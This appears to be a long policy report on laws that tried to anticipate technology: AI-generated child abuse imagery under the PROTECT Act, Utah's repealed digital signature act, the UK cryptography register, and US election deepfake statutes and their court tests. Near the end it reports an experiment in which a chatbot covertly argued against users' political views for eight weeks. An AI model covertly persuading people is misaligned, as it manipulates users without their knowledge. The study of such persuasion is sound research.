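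Congress's other route was obscenity law. A separate section of the PROTECT Act bans obscene images of minors in sexually explicit conduct, including drawings and computer images, even if the minor does not exist. Because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, this offence does not depend on *Ferber*, but prosecutors must satisfy all three *Miller* conditions.

### What came after 2022

Image generators that could run on a home computer became widely available in 2022. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US reporting line, counted about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The last figure overstates the rise in AI-made images because most of those reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images while screening data for training AI models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a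 British charity whose analysts assess the material themselves, found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024.

Congress correctly predicted what computers would be able to do but misjudged the timing. The 1996 Senate report described people using computers to alter innocent pictures from catalogues. Offenders can now produce new images from written descriptions. They can also alter photographs of children they know, often with nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nudes.

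Congress worried mainly that guilty people would pass off real images as artificial. Investigators now also have to deal with artificial images that look real, and may spend time searching for a child who does not exist instead of a real one. Congress also did not anticipate in its 1996 findings that the software might be built partly from abuse images. Researchers have found hundreds of them in a major dataset used to train image generators.

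This last discovery is relevant to Kennedy's prediction that artificial images would replace real ones, because a market in artificial images could increase demand for real ones if developers or users want them to train a model. The prediction has not been cleanly tested, however, because making or distributing obscene artificial images is also a crime, so offenders who switch to them still risk prosecution.

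### United States v. Anderegg

The leading case on wholly artificial images began in October 2023, when Meta reported an Instagram user who had apparently sent AI-made images to a minor. Prosecutors say the user was Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and that he made the images on his laptop with Stable Diffusion, a free image generator. According to The Independent, investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them depicting child sexual abuse.

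Prosecutors charged him under the obscenity section of the PROTECT Act with producing, distributing and possessing such images and sending them to a minor. They conceded that the images showed no actual child. This may be why they did not use the rewritten clause B, since he could have raised its defence.

The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously agreed on 25 August 2026. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) gives the full opinion. The court relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. *Osborne* makes an exception for images of real children, to protect those children. The government wanted the same exception for artificial images.

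The judges found that the government was repeating arguments the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. That ruling had left room for proof of a stronger link between artificial images and abuse, but the government offered no new evidence of one. The judges also looked at the research themselves, with inconclusive results. They admitted "some misgivings" about applying the old ruling to the new technology, but only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions.

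Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a separate one asking the Supreme Court for guidance, which Judge Joshua Kolar joined. Lee quoted Thomas's forecast and wrote that, according to some experts, the day it described may have arrived. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, Calvert (2026) also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

The ruling is narrow, and the charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor remain. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), another appeals court rejected a challenge by a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images, because obscenity is unprotected whether the children in it are real or fictional. People who make, send or receive obscene artificial images can still go to prison, but in three states the federal government cannot punish someone only for keeping them at home.

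### Why clause C lasted

Clause C, on altered images of an identifiable minor, has aged much better than clause B. In 2002 Kennedy noted that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are therefore closer to those in *Ferber*. The ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech*, published the day of the ruling, stressed that none of the groups opposing the act had challenged this clause. The Supreme Court has still not ruled on it directly, but appeals courts have upheld convictions under it. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), for example, the Fifth Circuit reasoned that an altered image can damage a real child's reputation and emotional well-being even though the abuse it shows never happened.

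The clause also relied less on the forecast being accurate. It covers an image that someone has "created, adapted, or modified" to show an identifiable minor, and those words apply to a generative model as easily as to the photo-editing software of 1996. The harm doesn't depend on whether viewers mistake the image for a photograph. A defendant can't escape liability by saying that the image is fake, the defence Congress feared most, because the clause covers fake images.

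The clause still has gaps. The act applies only to "sexually explicit conduct", and in 2001 the government assured the Supreme Court that this did not include innocuous images of naked children. A fake nude of a schoolgirl in an ordinary pose may therefore fall outside the act, even though its circulation can harm her badly. The clause also covers only images of a recognisable child. An image generator can combine features learned from thousands of photographs into a face that belongs to nobody, and prosecutors then have to rely on the obscenity offence.

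## Digital signature and encryption-provider laws, 1995 to 2006

The federal bans on online indecency and computer-made images failed largely because they restricted speech. Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 did not have that problem but also failed. The act was meant to make online trade easier and to prevent forgery and fraud. It assumed that people would sign internet contracts with one kind of encryption, and that companies licensed by the state would vouch for the signers' identities. Hardly anyone used this system, and Utah repealed the act in 2006.

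Biddle, in *Legislating Market Winners* (1997), summarised the reasoning behind digital signature laws. Internet trade was struggling because nobody could be sure who had sent a message. Digital signatures would solve this if certification authorities, companies that check identities, vouched for the signers. But no company would take on that job while its liability and the legal status of the signatures were uncertain, so legislatures had to settle both. If any step in this reasoning was wrong, the laws would be of little use.

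### How a digital signature works

*Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle 1996) explains that a digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are long numbers that software uses to scramble and unscramble text. Text scrambled with one key can be unscrambled only with the other. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.

1. The owner's software runs the order through a formula that produces a short code. If anyone changed a word of the order, the code would be different.
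2. The software scrambles the code with the owner's private key. The result is the signature, which goes to the seller with the order.
3. The seller's software unscrambles the signature with the owner's public key, calculates the code again from the order it received, and compares the two.

If the codes match, nobody has altered the order, and whoever signed it had the private key. But the seller doesn't know whose key it is, because a forger could publish a key under the café owner's name. A certification authority therefore checks the owner's identity and issues a certificate, an electronic statement that links the owner's name to the public key. The authority signs the certificate digitally, and a higher authority vouches for that signature. Thieves sometimes steal private keys, so someone must also publish a list of cancelled certificates.

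### What the Utah act required

Utah's act made a division of the state's Department of Commerce the highest certification authority and let it license the others. Companies could operate without a licence, but only certificates from licensed authorities brought the act's full legal benefits. A signature backed by such a certificate met any legal requirement for a signature. In a dispute, the court had to presume that the person named in the certificate had made the signature and had intended to sign.

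| Party | Main duties | Exposure to loss |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed authority | Post a bond or letter of credit (banks were exempt), use secure systems, pass yearly audits, check identities | Nothing for a forgery if it had followed the act; for a mistaken identity check, at most the sum stated in the certificate |
| Signer | Give true information, take reasonable care of the private key | No cap |
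| Recipient | Rely on a signature only when that is reasonable | The loss from a forgery, if relying on it was unreasonable |

Biddle's main objection was that signers carried too much of the risk. If a thief copies a café owner's private key from an office computer and orders $30,000 of equipment, a certification authority that has followed the rules owes nothing. The café owner must overcome the presumption of having signed the order, and even then may be liable for guarding the key carelessly. If the thief had used the owner's credit card instead, the law would have capped the owner's loss at $50.

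Utah was deliberately generous to certification authorities. American Banker's *Notaries in Cyberspace a New Role for Banks* suggested that the state hoped to attract them as Delaware attracts incorporations. But the authorities also needed customers, and the act gave people little reason to want certificates.

### Little use, then repeal

The first licence went to Digital Signature Trust, a subsidiary of a Salt Lake City bank. According to American Banker's *Zions Unit Leader Savors Digital ID Head Start*, Utah's governor declared a "Digital Signature Signing Day" and signed the proclamation digitally. The company later hired Alan Asay, the act's principal drafter. In 2000, *An Act Relating to Digital Signatures* made it optional, rather than mandatory, for the state's own division to act as a certification authority.

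The signatures did not catch on elsewhere either. Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, concluded that the number of internet contracts formed in reliance on such certificates was "trivially small in number, if not actually zero". VeriSign, a leading supplier, had installed more than 25,000 certificates for financial institutions' servers since 1998, but only about 345 that identified users. Winn found an exception in the electricity industry, where federal regulators required companies to use certificates to reserve transmission capacity. The companies did so within a closed system whose members had already accepted common rules.

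Online trade grew anyway. Consumers paid by credit card, and sellers checked billing addresses and ran fraud-detection software, much as mail-order firms did. *Utah's PKI experiment* (Udell, 2002) describes how the industry relied on the $50 cap on cardholders' liability for unauthorized charges and wrote off the remaining fraud as a business cost. Companies that regularly traded with each other agreed in advance how to identify themselves online and who would pay for errors.

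Public-key certificates did become essential to online shopping. Secure Sockets Layer, which protected card numbers on their way to a shop, used a certificate to identify the website's server. The customer's browser checked it automatically, and the customer signed nothing. Utah had correctly predicted that the technology would matter, but had written its law for certificates that identified people signing contracts.

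Private companies also took over the role that Utah had given to the state. Mueller (2026) writes in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* that early government efforts to regulate certification authorities "went nowhere" and that the internet industry built its own systems. Some government agencies run certification authorities within these systems, but states do not control the systems.

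Winn thought the word "signature" had misled people. Many contracts are valid without a signature, and businesses also judge a stranger by phone calls, references, reputation and credit reports. A digital signature proves only that someone used a key. If a password taped to a monitor unlocks that key, the signature can't show who was at the computer, let alone whether that person meant to make a contract. The act addressed this by presuming that the named person had signed, which did not make the signature more reliable.

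In December 2005 Windley, a former chief information officer of Utah, supported a state senator's plan to repeal the act because it was "not being used" (*Erasing the Digital Signature Law*). A House committee approved the bill unanimously in January 2006. The governor signed it on 10 March, eleven years after the act became law, and the repeal took effect on 1 May. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributed the repeal to the technology's failure to catch on in Utah and to the act's conflict with newer laws that favoured no particular technology.

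Repeal met little resistance because so few people had a stake in the act. But an unused law can still become entangled with other statutes. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's repeal bill, *S.B. 20*, also amended 12 other sections of state law, on matters as distant as notaries, limited liability companies and controlled substances.

### The warnings

Some of the experts closest to the act doubted that other states should copy it. An American Bar Association committee had worked with Utah on the act and endorsed it "in principle", but the committee postponed its own model law indefinitely. Its chair gave several reasons, including that agreement on one approach was unlikely. Another member, Peter Weiss, told Biddle that most of the committee thought laws like Utah's "simply unnecessary".

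In his 1997 article, Biddle also argued that legislators had written into law a business model that the market would not have produced on its own, and that they should instead remove specific, well-defined barriers to online trade. He suggested that such bills kept appearing partly because they suited supporters of key escrow, a policy of storing copies of people's encryption keys so that government investigators could obtain them.

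Melling, in *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act*, replied that legislators could avoid picking winners by writing default rules that private contracts could replace. Such rules would help companies with lawyers, but consumers could seldom negotiate better terms.

In October 1997, J. Scott Lowry, president of Digital Signature Trust, testified before a Senate subcommittee (*Prepared Testimony of Mr. J. Scott Lowry*). He distinguished "thick" state laws, which designed and regulated a whole system, from "thin" ones, which simply recognised electronic documents and signatures. He asked Congress for a thin law and for businesses to be free to divide risks by contract. His company stood to gain from a national law because 36 states had passed or were considering bills, and it would otherwise have to deal with many different state laws.

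### The uniform act and E-SIGN

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model text for states to adopt, set few requirements. Congress then passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), which the president signed on 30 June 2000. Udell (2000), in *Digital Signature Laws*, noted that E-SIGN shared much of its language with the uniform act. Both laws give electronic records and signatures the same legal standing as paper ones. An electronic signature can be any sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign, so a typed name or a click on "I agree" can count as one.

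The uniform act also handles disputes differently. If the café owner denies having ordered the equipment, the seller must prove that the owner did, using any available evidence. Winn approved of this because the party trying to enforce an online contract is usually a business, which can afford to choose or develop better security. She compared it with the rules for cash machines, which limit customers' losses and leave banks to choose the technology.

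Both laws are still in force, and every state except New York has adopted the uniform act. People have also used the general wording outside commerce. In Utah, supporters of online petitions relied on the state's version of the act to argue that voters could sign electronically (Etopia News, 2011).

The minimal, neutrally worded laws lasted partly because they were meant to do less, but they weren't simple. In *The Electronic Signatures Act*, Freedman (2001) found E-SIGN ambiguous and inconsistent in places. Neutral wording also didn't solve the problem that had worried Utah, which was how to identify people online reliably. In *US and EU Regulatory Competition and Authentication Standards in Electronic Commerce*, Winn (2006) judged that neither the American approach nor the more prescriptive European one had produced a reliable way to do this.

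### The UK register that never opened

The UK Parliament made a similar forecast but planned for the possibility that it was wrong. Part I of the *Electronic Communications Act 2000* required the government to keep a public register of approved providers of "cryptography support services", such as companies that issued certificates or encrypted messages for others. Providers would have to pass an independent quality assessment to join.

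Ministers wanted the industry to regulate itself and kept Part I in reserve. Under section 16, Part I would take effect only when a minister ordered it to, and it would be repealed automatically if no minister did so within five years. The industry set up its own voluntary approval scheme, tScheme, and the government never opened the register. Part I lapsed on 25 May 2005, according to the official annotated text of the act.

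Parliament thus removed an unused scheme without spending any time on it, while Utah needed a bill. Section 16 also differed from an ordinary sunset clause, which would have ended the register even if providers had come to depend on it. However, five years may be too short for such a standby power if the harm arrives late. A government that needed the register in 2006 would have had to ask Parliament to legislate again.

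The case doesn't prove that the threat of regulation made the industry behave well, because demand for these signatures was weak in the UK too and there may have been little misconduct to prevent. By comparison, Part II of the same statute, the *Electronic Communications Act 2000*, remains in force. It lets courts accept electronic signatures as evidence without requiring a particular technology.

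### Was Utah right to try?

The best defence of Utah's law is that some legislature had to act before anyone knew how strangers would make contracts online. Waiting in 1995 might have left a promising technology in legal doubt. Utah also limited the damage by making licences voluntary and leaving other kinds of signature valid under existing law, so a business that ignored the scheme lost little.

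Other legislatures could learn from Utah's results. Lowry brought his experience of the state's system to Congress, and in comments on Financial Cryptography's *DigSig News* (2006), Daniel Greenwood recalled spending years promoting laws that, unlike Utah's, accepted any technology. But some legislatures copied the act before those results were known. Washington State passed a bill modelled on it in March 1996, barely a year after Utah, and Malaysia also enacted a law based on it.

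Ian Grigg, who wrote the Financial Cryptography post, blamed Utah-style laws for holding digital signatures back. This is hard to establish, since the signatures also failed to catch on in states without such laws. Another possible explanation is that few people saw a reason to buy a key. A reader replying to Grigg reported that most Estonians already had a key pair because the government had put one on their national identity cards. Windley similarly wanted Utah to issue a digital signature with every driving licence, which would have given residents a key whether or not they saw a reason to buy one. The 1995 act instead regulated the sellers and left residents to buy keys themselves.

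## The first election deepfake laws: Texas and California, 2019

In 2019 Texas and California passed the first US laws against election deepfakes. Legislators in both states feared that a convincing fake of a candidate would reach voters days before an election, too late for anyone to expose it. Campaigns now routinely make AI videos of their opponents, but mostly under their own names and often as caricature. There is no known conviction or court ruling under either law.

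### The 2019 forecast

The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019) includes a statement by the bill's sponsor, state senator Bryan Hughes. He wrote that publicly available tools could study pictures of a person and generate a video of that person saying or doing something invented. He thought a general ban on the technology would probably be unconstitutional, so the bill dealt only with "what may be its greatest potential threat: the electoral process". His statement gives no example of this having happened, and the Texas House Elections Committee's *Bill Analysis* likewise mentions only "growing concern". The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 0 and the House by 141 to 3.

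Assemblyman Marc Berman, who sponsored California's law, had the 2020 presidential election in mind. He called deepfakes "a powerful and dangerous new tool" for misinformation campaigns (Marc Berman's office, 2019). Unlike Hughes, he could cite real incidents, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2022) later listed three of them.

In May 2019 someone slowed down genuine footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to make her seem drunk. More than two million people watched it on one site. In Gabon, soldiers attempted a coup after people began to suspect that a video of the long-absent president was a deepfake. A Flemish socialist party had commissioned a fake video of Donald Trump urging Belgians to leave the international climate accords. The fake Trump says at the end that the video isn't real, but the party left that line out of the subtitles.

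None of these was the harm that Berman's bill described. The Pelosi video needed no AI, the trouble in Gabon came from people doubting a video, and the Belgian fake came openly from a political party. Events over the next seven years resembled these cases more than they resembled the forecast.

### The Texas wording

Texas banned deepfake videos in the last 30 days before an election, with penalties of up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. The House removed the reference to artificial intelligence from the Senate's first version, but the final wording has several limits besides covering only video.

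The Texas law applies only if the same person creates the video and causes its publication, which seems to excuse someone who finds a stranger's fake and sends it to a million followers. The video must also appear to show "a real person", who need not be the candidate. A fake of a candidate's husband would count, but a video of an invented eyewitness describing a bribe that never happened would not.

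The person must also seem to be "performing an action that did not occur in reality". Hughes's statement and the House committee had both described fakes that made people appear to say things, but the statute mentions only actions. A court would probably treat speaking as an action, though a defendant could dispute it. The statute has no exception for satire, so a satirist has to rely on the "intent to deceive" requirement.

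In 2024 a campaign mailer attacked Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, with faked images. According to The Texas Tribune, the Texas law did not apply because the mailer contained photographs rather than video, and because its senders had mailed it just outside the 30 days before the election. Giovanni Capriglione, who chaired a House committee that discussed the mailer, asked what a video was "but multiple images played really quickly", and suggested that the Legislature might need to update the law. The Legislature has not done so. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, which follows state bills on election deepfakes, lists five Texas bills that failed in June 2025, including Phelan's own H.B. 366, which had passed the House.

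In the other dispute, Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor, posted two AI-generated videos of Vikki Goodwin, his Democratic opponent (Leggio, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*). Goodwin filed a criminal complaint with the Travis County sheriff on 19 September 2026, 45 days before election day. She argued that the law already applied because in-person early voting would begin on 19 October and postal ballots would go out soon. Counted back from the start of early voting, the 30-day period began on the day she complained, when the videos were still online. Patrick's campaign deleted them the next day.

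Patrick's spokesman said that the videos were "an obvious parody" and that the campaign had published nothing within 30 days of the election. The second point fits the ordinary meaning of the statute better than Goodwin's reading. But her complaint exposes a weakness in the forecast, which assumed that everyone votes on one day. No outcome of the complaint appears to be public.

### The California wording

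California's Assembly Bill 730 was broader. The California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting (2019), which Berman himself chaired, noted that the bill applied to deceptive manipulation by any tool, although deepfakes had prompted it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2019, along with AB 602, a separate law on sexual deepfakes.

| | Texas, SB 751 | California, AB 730 |
|---|---|---|
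| Medium | Video | Image, audio or video |
| Who appears in it | Any real person | A candidate |
| Forbidden conduct | Creating the video and causing its publication | Distributing it |
| State of mind | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knowing or reckless falsehood, and intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter |
| Period | 30 days | 60 days |
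| Label saying it is manipulated | Not mentioned | Removes liability |
| Satire and parody | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Enforcement | Criminal prosecution | Lawsuit by the candidate for an injunction or damages |
| Expiry date | None | Originally 1 January 2023 |

To rely on a label, the distributor of a video must keep the words "This video has been manipulated" on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text. For an audio recording, a speaker must read the notice at the beginning and end, and every two minutes in between if the recording is longer than that. A candidate who sues must prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits.

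The definition covers a recording if a reasonable person would take it for authentic and would get a "fundamentally different understanding" from it than from the "unaltered, original version." This second test suits the Pelosi video, which had an original, but a video generated from a written description has no original to compare it with. A court might treat the absence of any real event as the original, but the wording fits the doctored footage of 2019 better than the generated footage that followed.

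The legislature also narrowed the bill. In July, the California Broadcasters Association warned that it would put stations "in extreme jeopardy" (Courthouse News, 2019). The final text exempted stations even when a campaign paid them to show a deepfake, and it left online services' protection under Section 230 unchanged. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union of California objected that the bill was therefore least likely to apply where voters were most likely to see deepfakes, though the coalition thought federal law made this unavoidable. A candidate could still sue the person or committee that distributed a deepfake, which is useful against a rival campaign but not against an anonymous account abroad.

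Supporters and opponents also disagreed about whether the bill violated free speech. Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it constitutional because it punished only knowing or reckless falsehoods, the standard for defamation of public figures. The California News Publishers Association answered that a federal appeals court had struck down an Ohio law on false campaign statements in 2016, partly because nothing guaranteed a decision before election day. AB 730 gave candidates priority in court but didn't guarantee a decision by then either.

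### An expiry date, moved twice

AB 730 was due to expire on 1 January 2023. A 2022 law, AB 972, extended it to 1 January 2027 (California Senate Committee on Elections and Constitutional Amendments, 2026). In September 2026 Newsom signed *Assembly Bill No. 686* (California Legislature, 2026), which extended it to 1 January 2031 without changing the prohibition, so the law is still in force.

If the California legislature ever lets its 2019 deepfake law expire, an older law on altered campaign photographs will take effect again. In 1997, a candidate for the Illinois legislature pasted his own face over someone else's in a photograph of a bill-signing ceremony. California responded the next year by requiring a notice on campaign pictures with a candidate's image superimposed on them, and did not update that law for more than 20 years.

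Legislators had little evidence of the law's effects at either renewal. In 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff knew of no court ruling that used the law, and no case brought under it or against it. The only sign of its influence they could find was that in September 2020 the makers of Impressions, an app for creating celebrity deepfakes, removed Donald Trump from the app's list, citing concerns about AB 730 among other reasons. The staff found "scant evidence" that the law had either deterred deepfakes or chilled legitimate speech, and inferred from this lack of evidence that extending it for four more years would do no great harm.

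The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) adopted that earlier analysis and had received no statements of support or opposition. It added only that a federal court had blocked the state from enforcing AB 2839, a broader 2024 law, against the people who challenged it, and that AB 730 did not seem to be at risk. AB 730's expiry date made the legislature review the law twice, but there was almost no evidence to review because the law does not require anyone to record complaints, lawsuits or fakes.

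### The cases closest to the forecast

In September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording spread on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. It appeared during a legally required pause in campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's party came second. Nobody has established whether the recording affected the result, and polls had already shown a close race.

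In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording.

SB 751 covers only video, so it would not have applied to the call. California's 2019 law is broader but might not have applied either. It concerns candidates who will "appear on the ballot", and Biden was running in New Hampshire only as a write-in candidate. It requires an intent to injure the candidate's reputation or to deceive someone into voting for or against a candidate, but the call told people to stay at home. It also requires a comparison with the original recording, and there was none. Judges might have read all three provisions broadly, but a prosecutor or candidate would not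 want a case to depend on that.

The authorities had to use older laws. The Federal Communications Commission proposed a $6 million fine, and New Hampshire indicted Kramer on more than a dozen counts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The commission later imposed the fine under a law against disguising the number a call comes from. It also declared that cloned voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 statute on automated calls. The statute could cover the practice three decades later because it describes what the listener hears. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

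The criminal case, in which prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, went worse. He admitted arranging the call and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved it. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. The facts were as clear as they are likely to be in such a case. A specific deepfake offence might have made conviction easier, but only if its drafters had anticipated fake phone calls.

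The closest match to the forecast came in Ireland in October 2025. Days before the presidential election, a fake television news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Connolly denied it at once, Meta removed the video, and she won by a landslide. Quick exposure can defeat such an attack, at least when the lie is easy to check and the race isn't close.

### What the counts show

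Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, examined every case in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They assessed the purpose of each item and estimated the cost of making something similar without AI. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to read the news because they feared government retaliation. In the deceptive cases, the makers could usually have achieved much the same with ordinary editing or an actor, at modest cost.

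The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found something similar. In May 2024 its researchers reported signs of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections that had taken place since January 2023 or were due in 2024. Later that year they counted 16 viral AI fakes or pieces of AI disinformation during the British general election, and 11 during the French and European Parliament elections combined. They found no evidence that AI had changed a result, but they worried that it was damaging trust in what people see online.

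These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed, so they might miss a convincing one shared in a private messaging group. But the candidate shown in a fake would probably notice it if it reached enough people to swing a national election.

### The 2026 midterms

AI-made political material became common in the US in 2026, and the people making it were mostly campaign professionals. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) counted almost 170 ads in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Ten days later, Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) cited a count of more than 220 by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising. Spending for the whole election reached $187 million, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That was more than 3,000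 times the figure for 2024, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in that cycle. Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads.

*Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026) describes AI-generated scenes of Senator John Cornyn dancing with Congresswoman Jasmine Crockett, and of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, singing in a dress. An ad from Cornyn's side showed a Republican rival, Wesley Hunt, parading a Pomeranian. A consulting firm made that ad in a day, and it won four industry awards.

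Viewers are unlikely to think that Hunt really posed with the dog to help Cornyn. Such ads ridicule a candidate, as political cartoons do, and the satire exemption in California's law would probably protect them. Other ads are harder to classify, because a realistic fake can show a candidate saying something that voters believe the candidate really said. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a finding that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. That figure does not measure how many viewers were fooled, but it means that viewers of those videos had to judge for themselves what was real.

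Deepfakes also appeared earlier in the campaign than legislators had expected. PolitiFact found that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads mocking Talarico almost six months before the vote, when the Texas law did not yet apply to the general election. An earlier fake of Talarico, in March, raised the same issue. KEYT described the Texas law as one of the country's strictest but noted that it covers only the final month. The legislators of 2019 had pictured a single devastating clip released too late for anyone to answer, but a campaign that can make a new clip every day does not need to wait for October.

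It is hard to tell whether any of this worked. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) notes that Talarico won despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. But one victory can't show that the ads had no effect, because nobody knows what the margin would have been without them.

### Calling real footage fake

Legislators also foresaw another danger. The 2019 Assembly analysis quoted Berman's warning that deepfakes make it easier to "dismiss real events as fake", a benefit to dishonest politicians that he called the "liar's dividend". Neither state's law covers a politician who calls a genuine recording a deepfake, because that politician has not made one.

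In August 2024 Trump claimed a photograph of the crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport in Detroit was an AI fake, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it. In September 2025 he said a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, after his staff had indicated it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

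In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can win back support by falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who saw reports of real political scandals, in some cases followed by the politician's false claim. The claim won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but made little or no difference when people had seen it on video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was widespread, and people may trust video less now.

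The coalition against AB 730 had warned that the law could make this worse. A candidate could sue over a genuine recording, and since courts might not decide before election day, the lawsuit alone would make the claim of fakery more believable. There are no known lawsuits under the law, so the warning is untested. It still deserves attention, because a law meant to remove fakes encourages people to believe the recordings that remain and to take a candidate's formal challenge to a recording seriously.

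### Persuasion without a fake

All the cases so far involve a false picture, a false voice or a false denial. Recent experiments suggest that AI may influence voters more by arguing with them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

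In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points.

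Neither of the 2019 laws covers such a conversation, because it depicts no real person saying or doing anything. Widening the definition of a deepfake would not help. It is also unclear whether lawmakers should forbid these conversations, since the purpose of a campaign is to change voters' minds by argument, and US courts protect that kind of speech most strongly. The experiments measured opinions on a policy and willingness to donate, not votes, and a voter in a real campaign can close the chat window. But if AI does come to sway elections mainly in this way, laws about forged recordings will have targeted the wrong activity.

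### Deterrence, or luck

Defenders of the 2019 laws can reply that the laws kept the predicted video from appearing, and there is some evidence for this. Impressions withdrew its Trump deepfakes before the 2020 election, and Patrick's campaign deleted its videos a day after Goodwin's complaint. Patrick's spokesman relied on the 30-day limit, and the Phelan mailer went out just before the same limit took effect. Campaigns that expect to be identified seem to respond to such rules, though perhaps only by publishing earlier.

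The other states provide a rough test of whether the Texas and California laws prevented a wave of fake candidate videos. Public Citizen's tracker lists no further election deepfake law until Minnesota and Washington State passed theirs in May 2023, so 48 states had no such law during the 2020 and 2022 elections. If the two laws were preventing a wave, some of those 48 states should have had one, and there is no well-known case of that. The laws may have deterred a few people in Texas and California, but deterrence can't explain why the other states saw no such wave.

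Deepfakes were rare in the 2020 election partly because a convincing fake video of a candidate still took skill and time to make. That was no longer true by 2024, but Kapoor and Narayanan still found that AI gave deceivers little they could not already get cheaply. Slowing down a video of Nancy Pelosi, for example, is enough to make her look drunk. Partisans who already believe the worst of a candidate will share a crude fake as readily as a perfect one, and other people will usually hear the denial.

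Luck may also have played a part. Slovakia's recording came at an especially bad moment in a close race, and a similar fake could still decide an election somewhere. That possibility is the best remaining argument for a law like California's, which at least lets a candidate ask a judge for an order against the distributor within days. The publishers' association doubted in 2019 that a court could act fast enough, and no known case has tested this.

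## Broader election deepfake laws in court, 2024 to 2026

Texas's 2019 law did not cover faked photographs on a mailer, and California's might not have covered the fake Biden phone call. Later laws in Minnesota (2023), California (2024) and Montana (2025) used wider wording that closed some of these gaps but also covered parodies and campaign caricatures, and people who made or shared them sued. Federal judges have barred California and Montana from enforcing their laws against the plaintiffs. Minnesota's law is still enforceable only because no court has decided whether it is constitutional.

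### What California added in 2024

On 17 September 2024 Governor Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute them, and AB 2655 to the platforms that host them. The 2019 law, AB 730, stayed in force.

| | AB 730, 2019 | AB 2839, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Media | Image, audio or video that differs from an original | Any digitally created or altered audio or visual media that would pass for an authentic record |
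| Subject | A candidate | Candidates, elected officials, election officials, ballots, voting machines and voting sites |
| Period | 60 days before an election | 120 days before, and 60 days after unless the fake shows a candidate |
| Harm | Intent to injure a reputation or deceive a voter | Content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result |
| Who may sue | The candidate | The government and anyone who receives the content |
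| Satire | Exempt | Exempt only with a label |

Dropping the comparison with an original improved the law, because it then clearly covered fully generated videos. The wider list of subjects would also have covered a fake of poll workers burning ballots the night after a vote, which the 2019 law left out.

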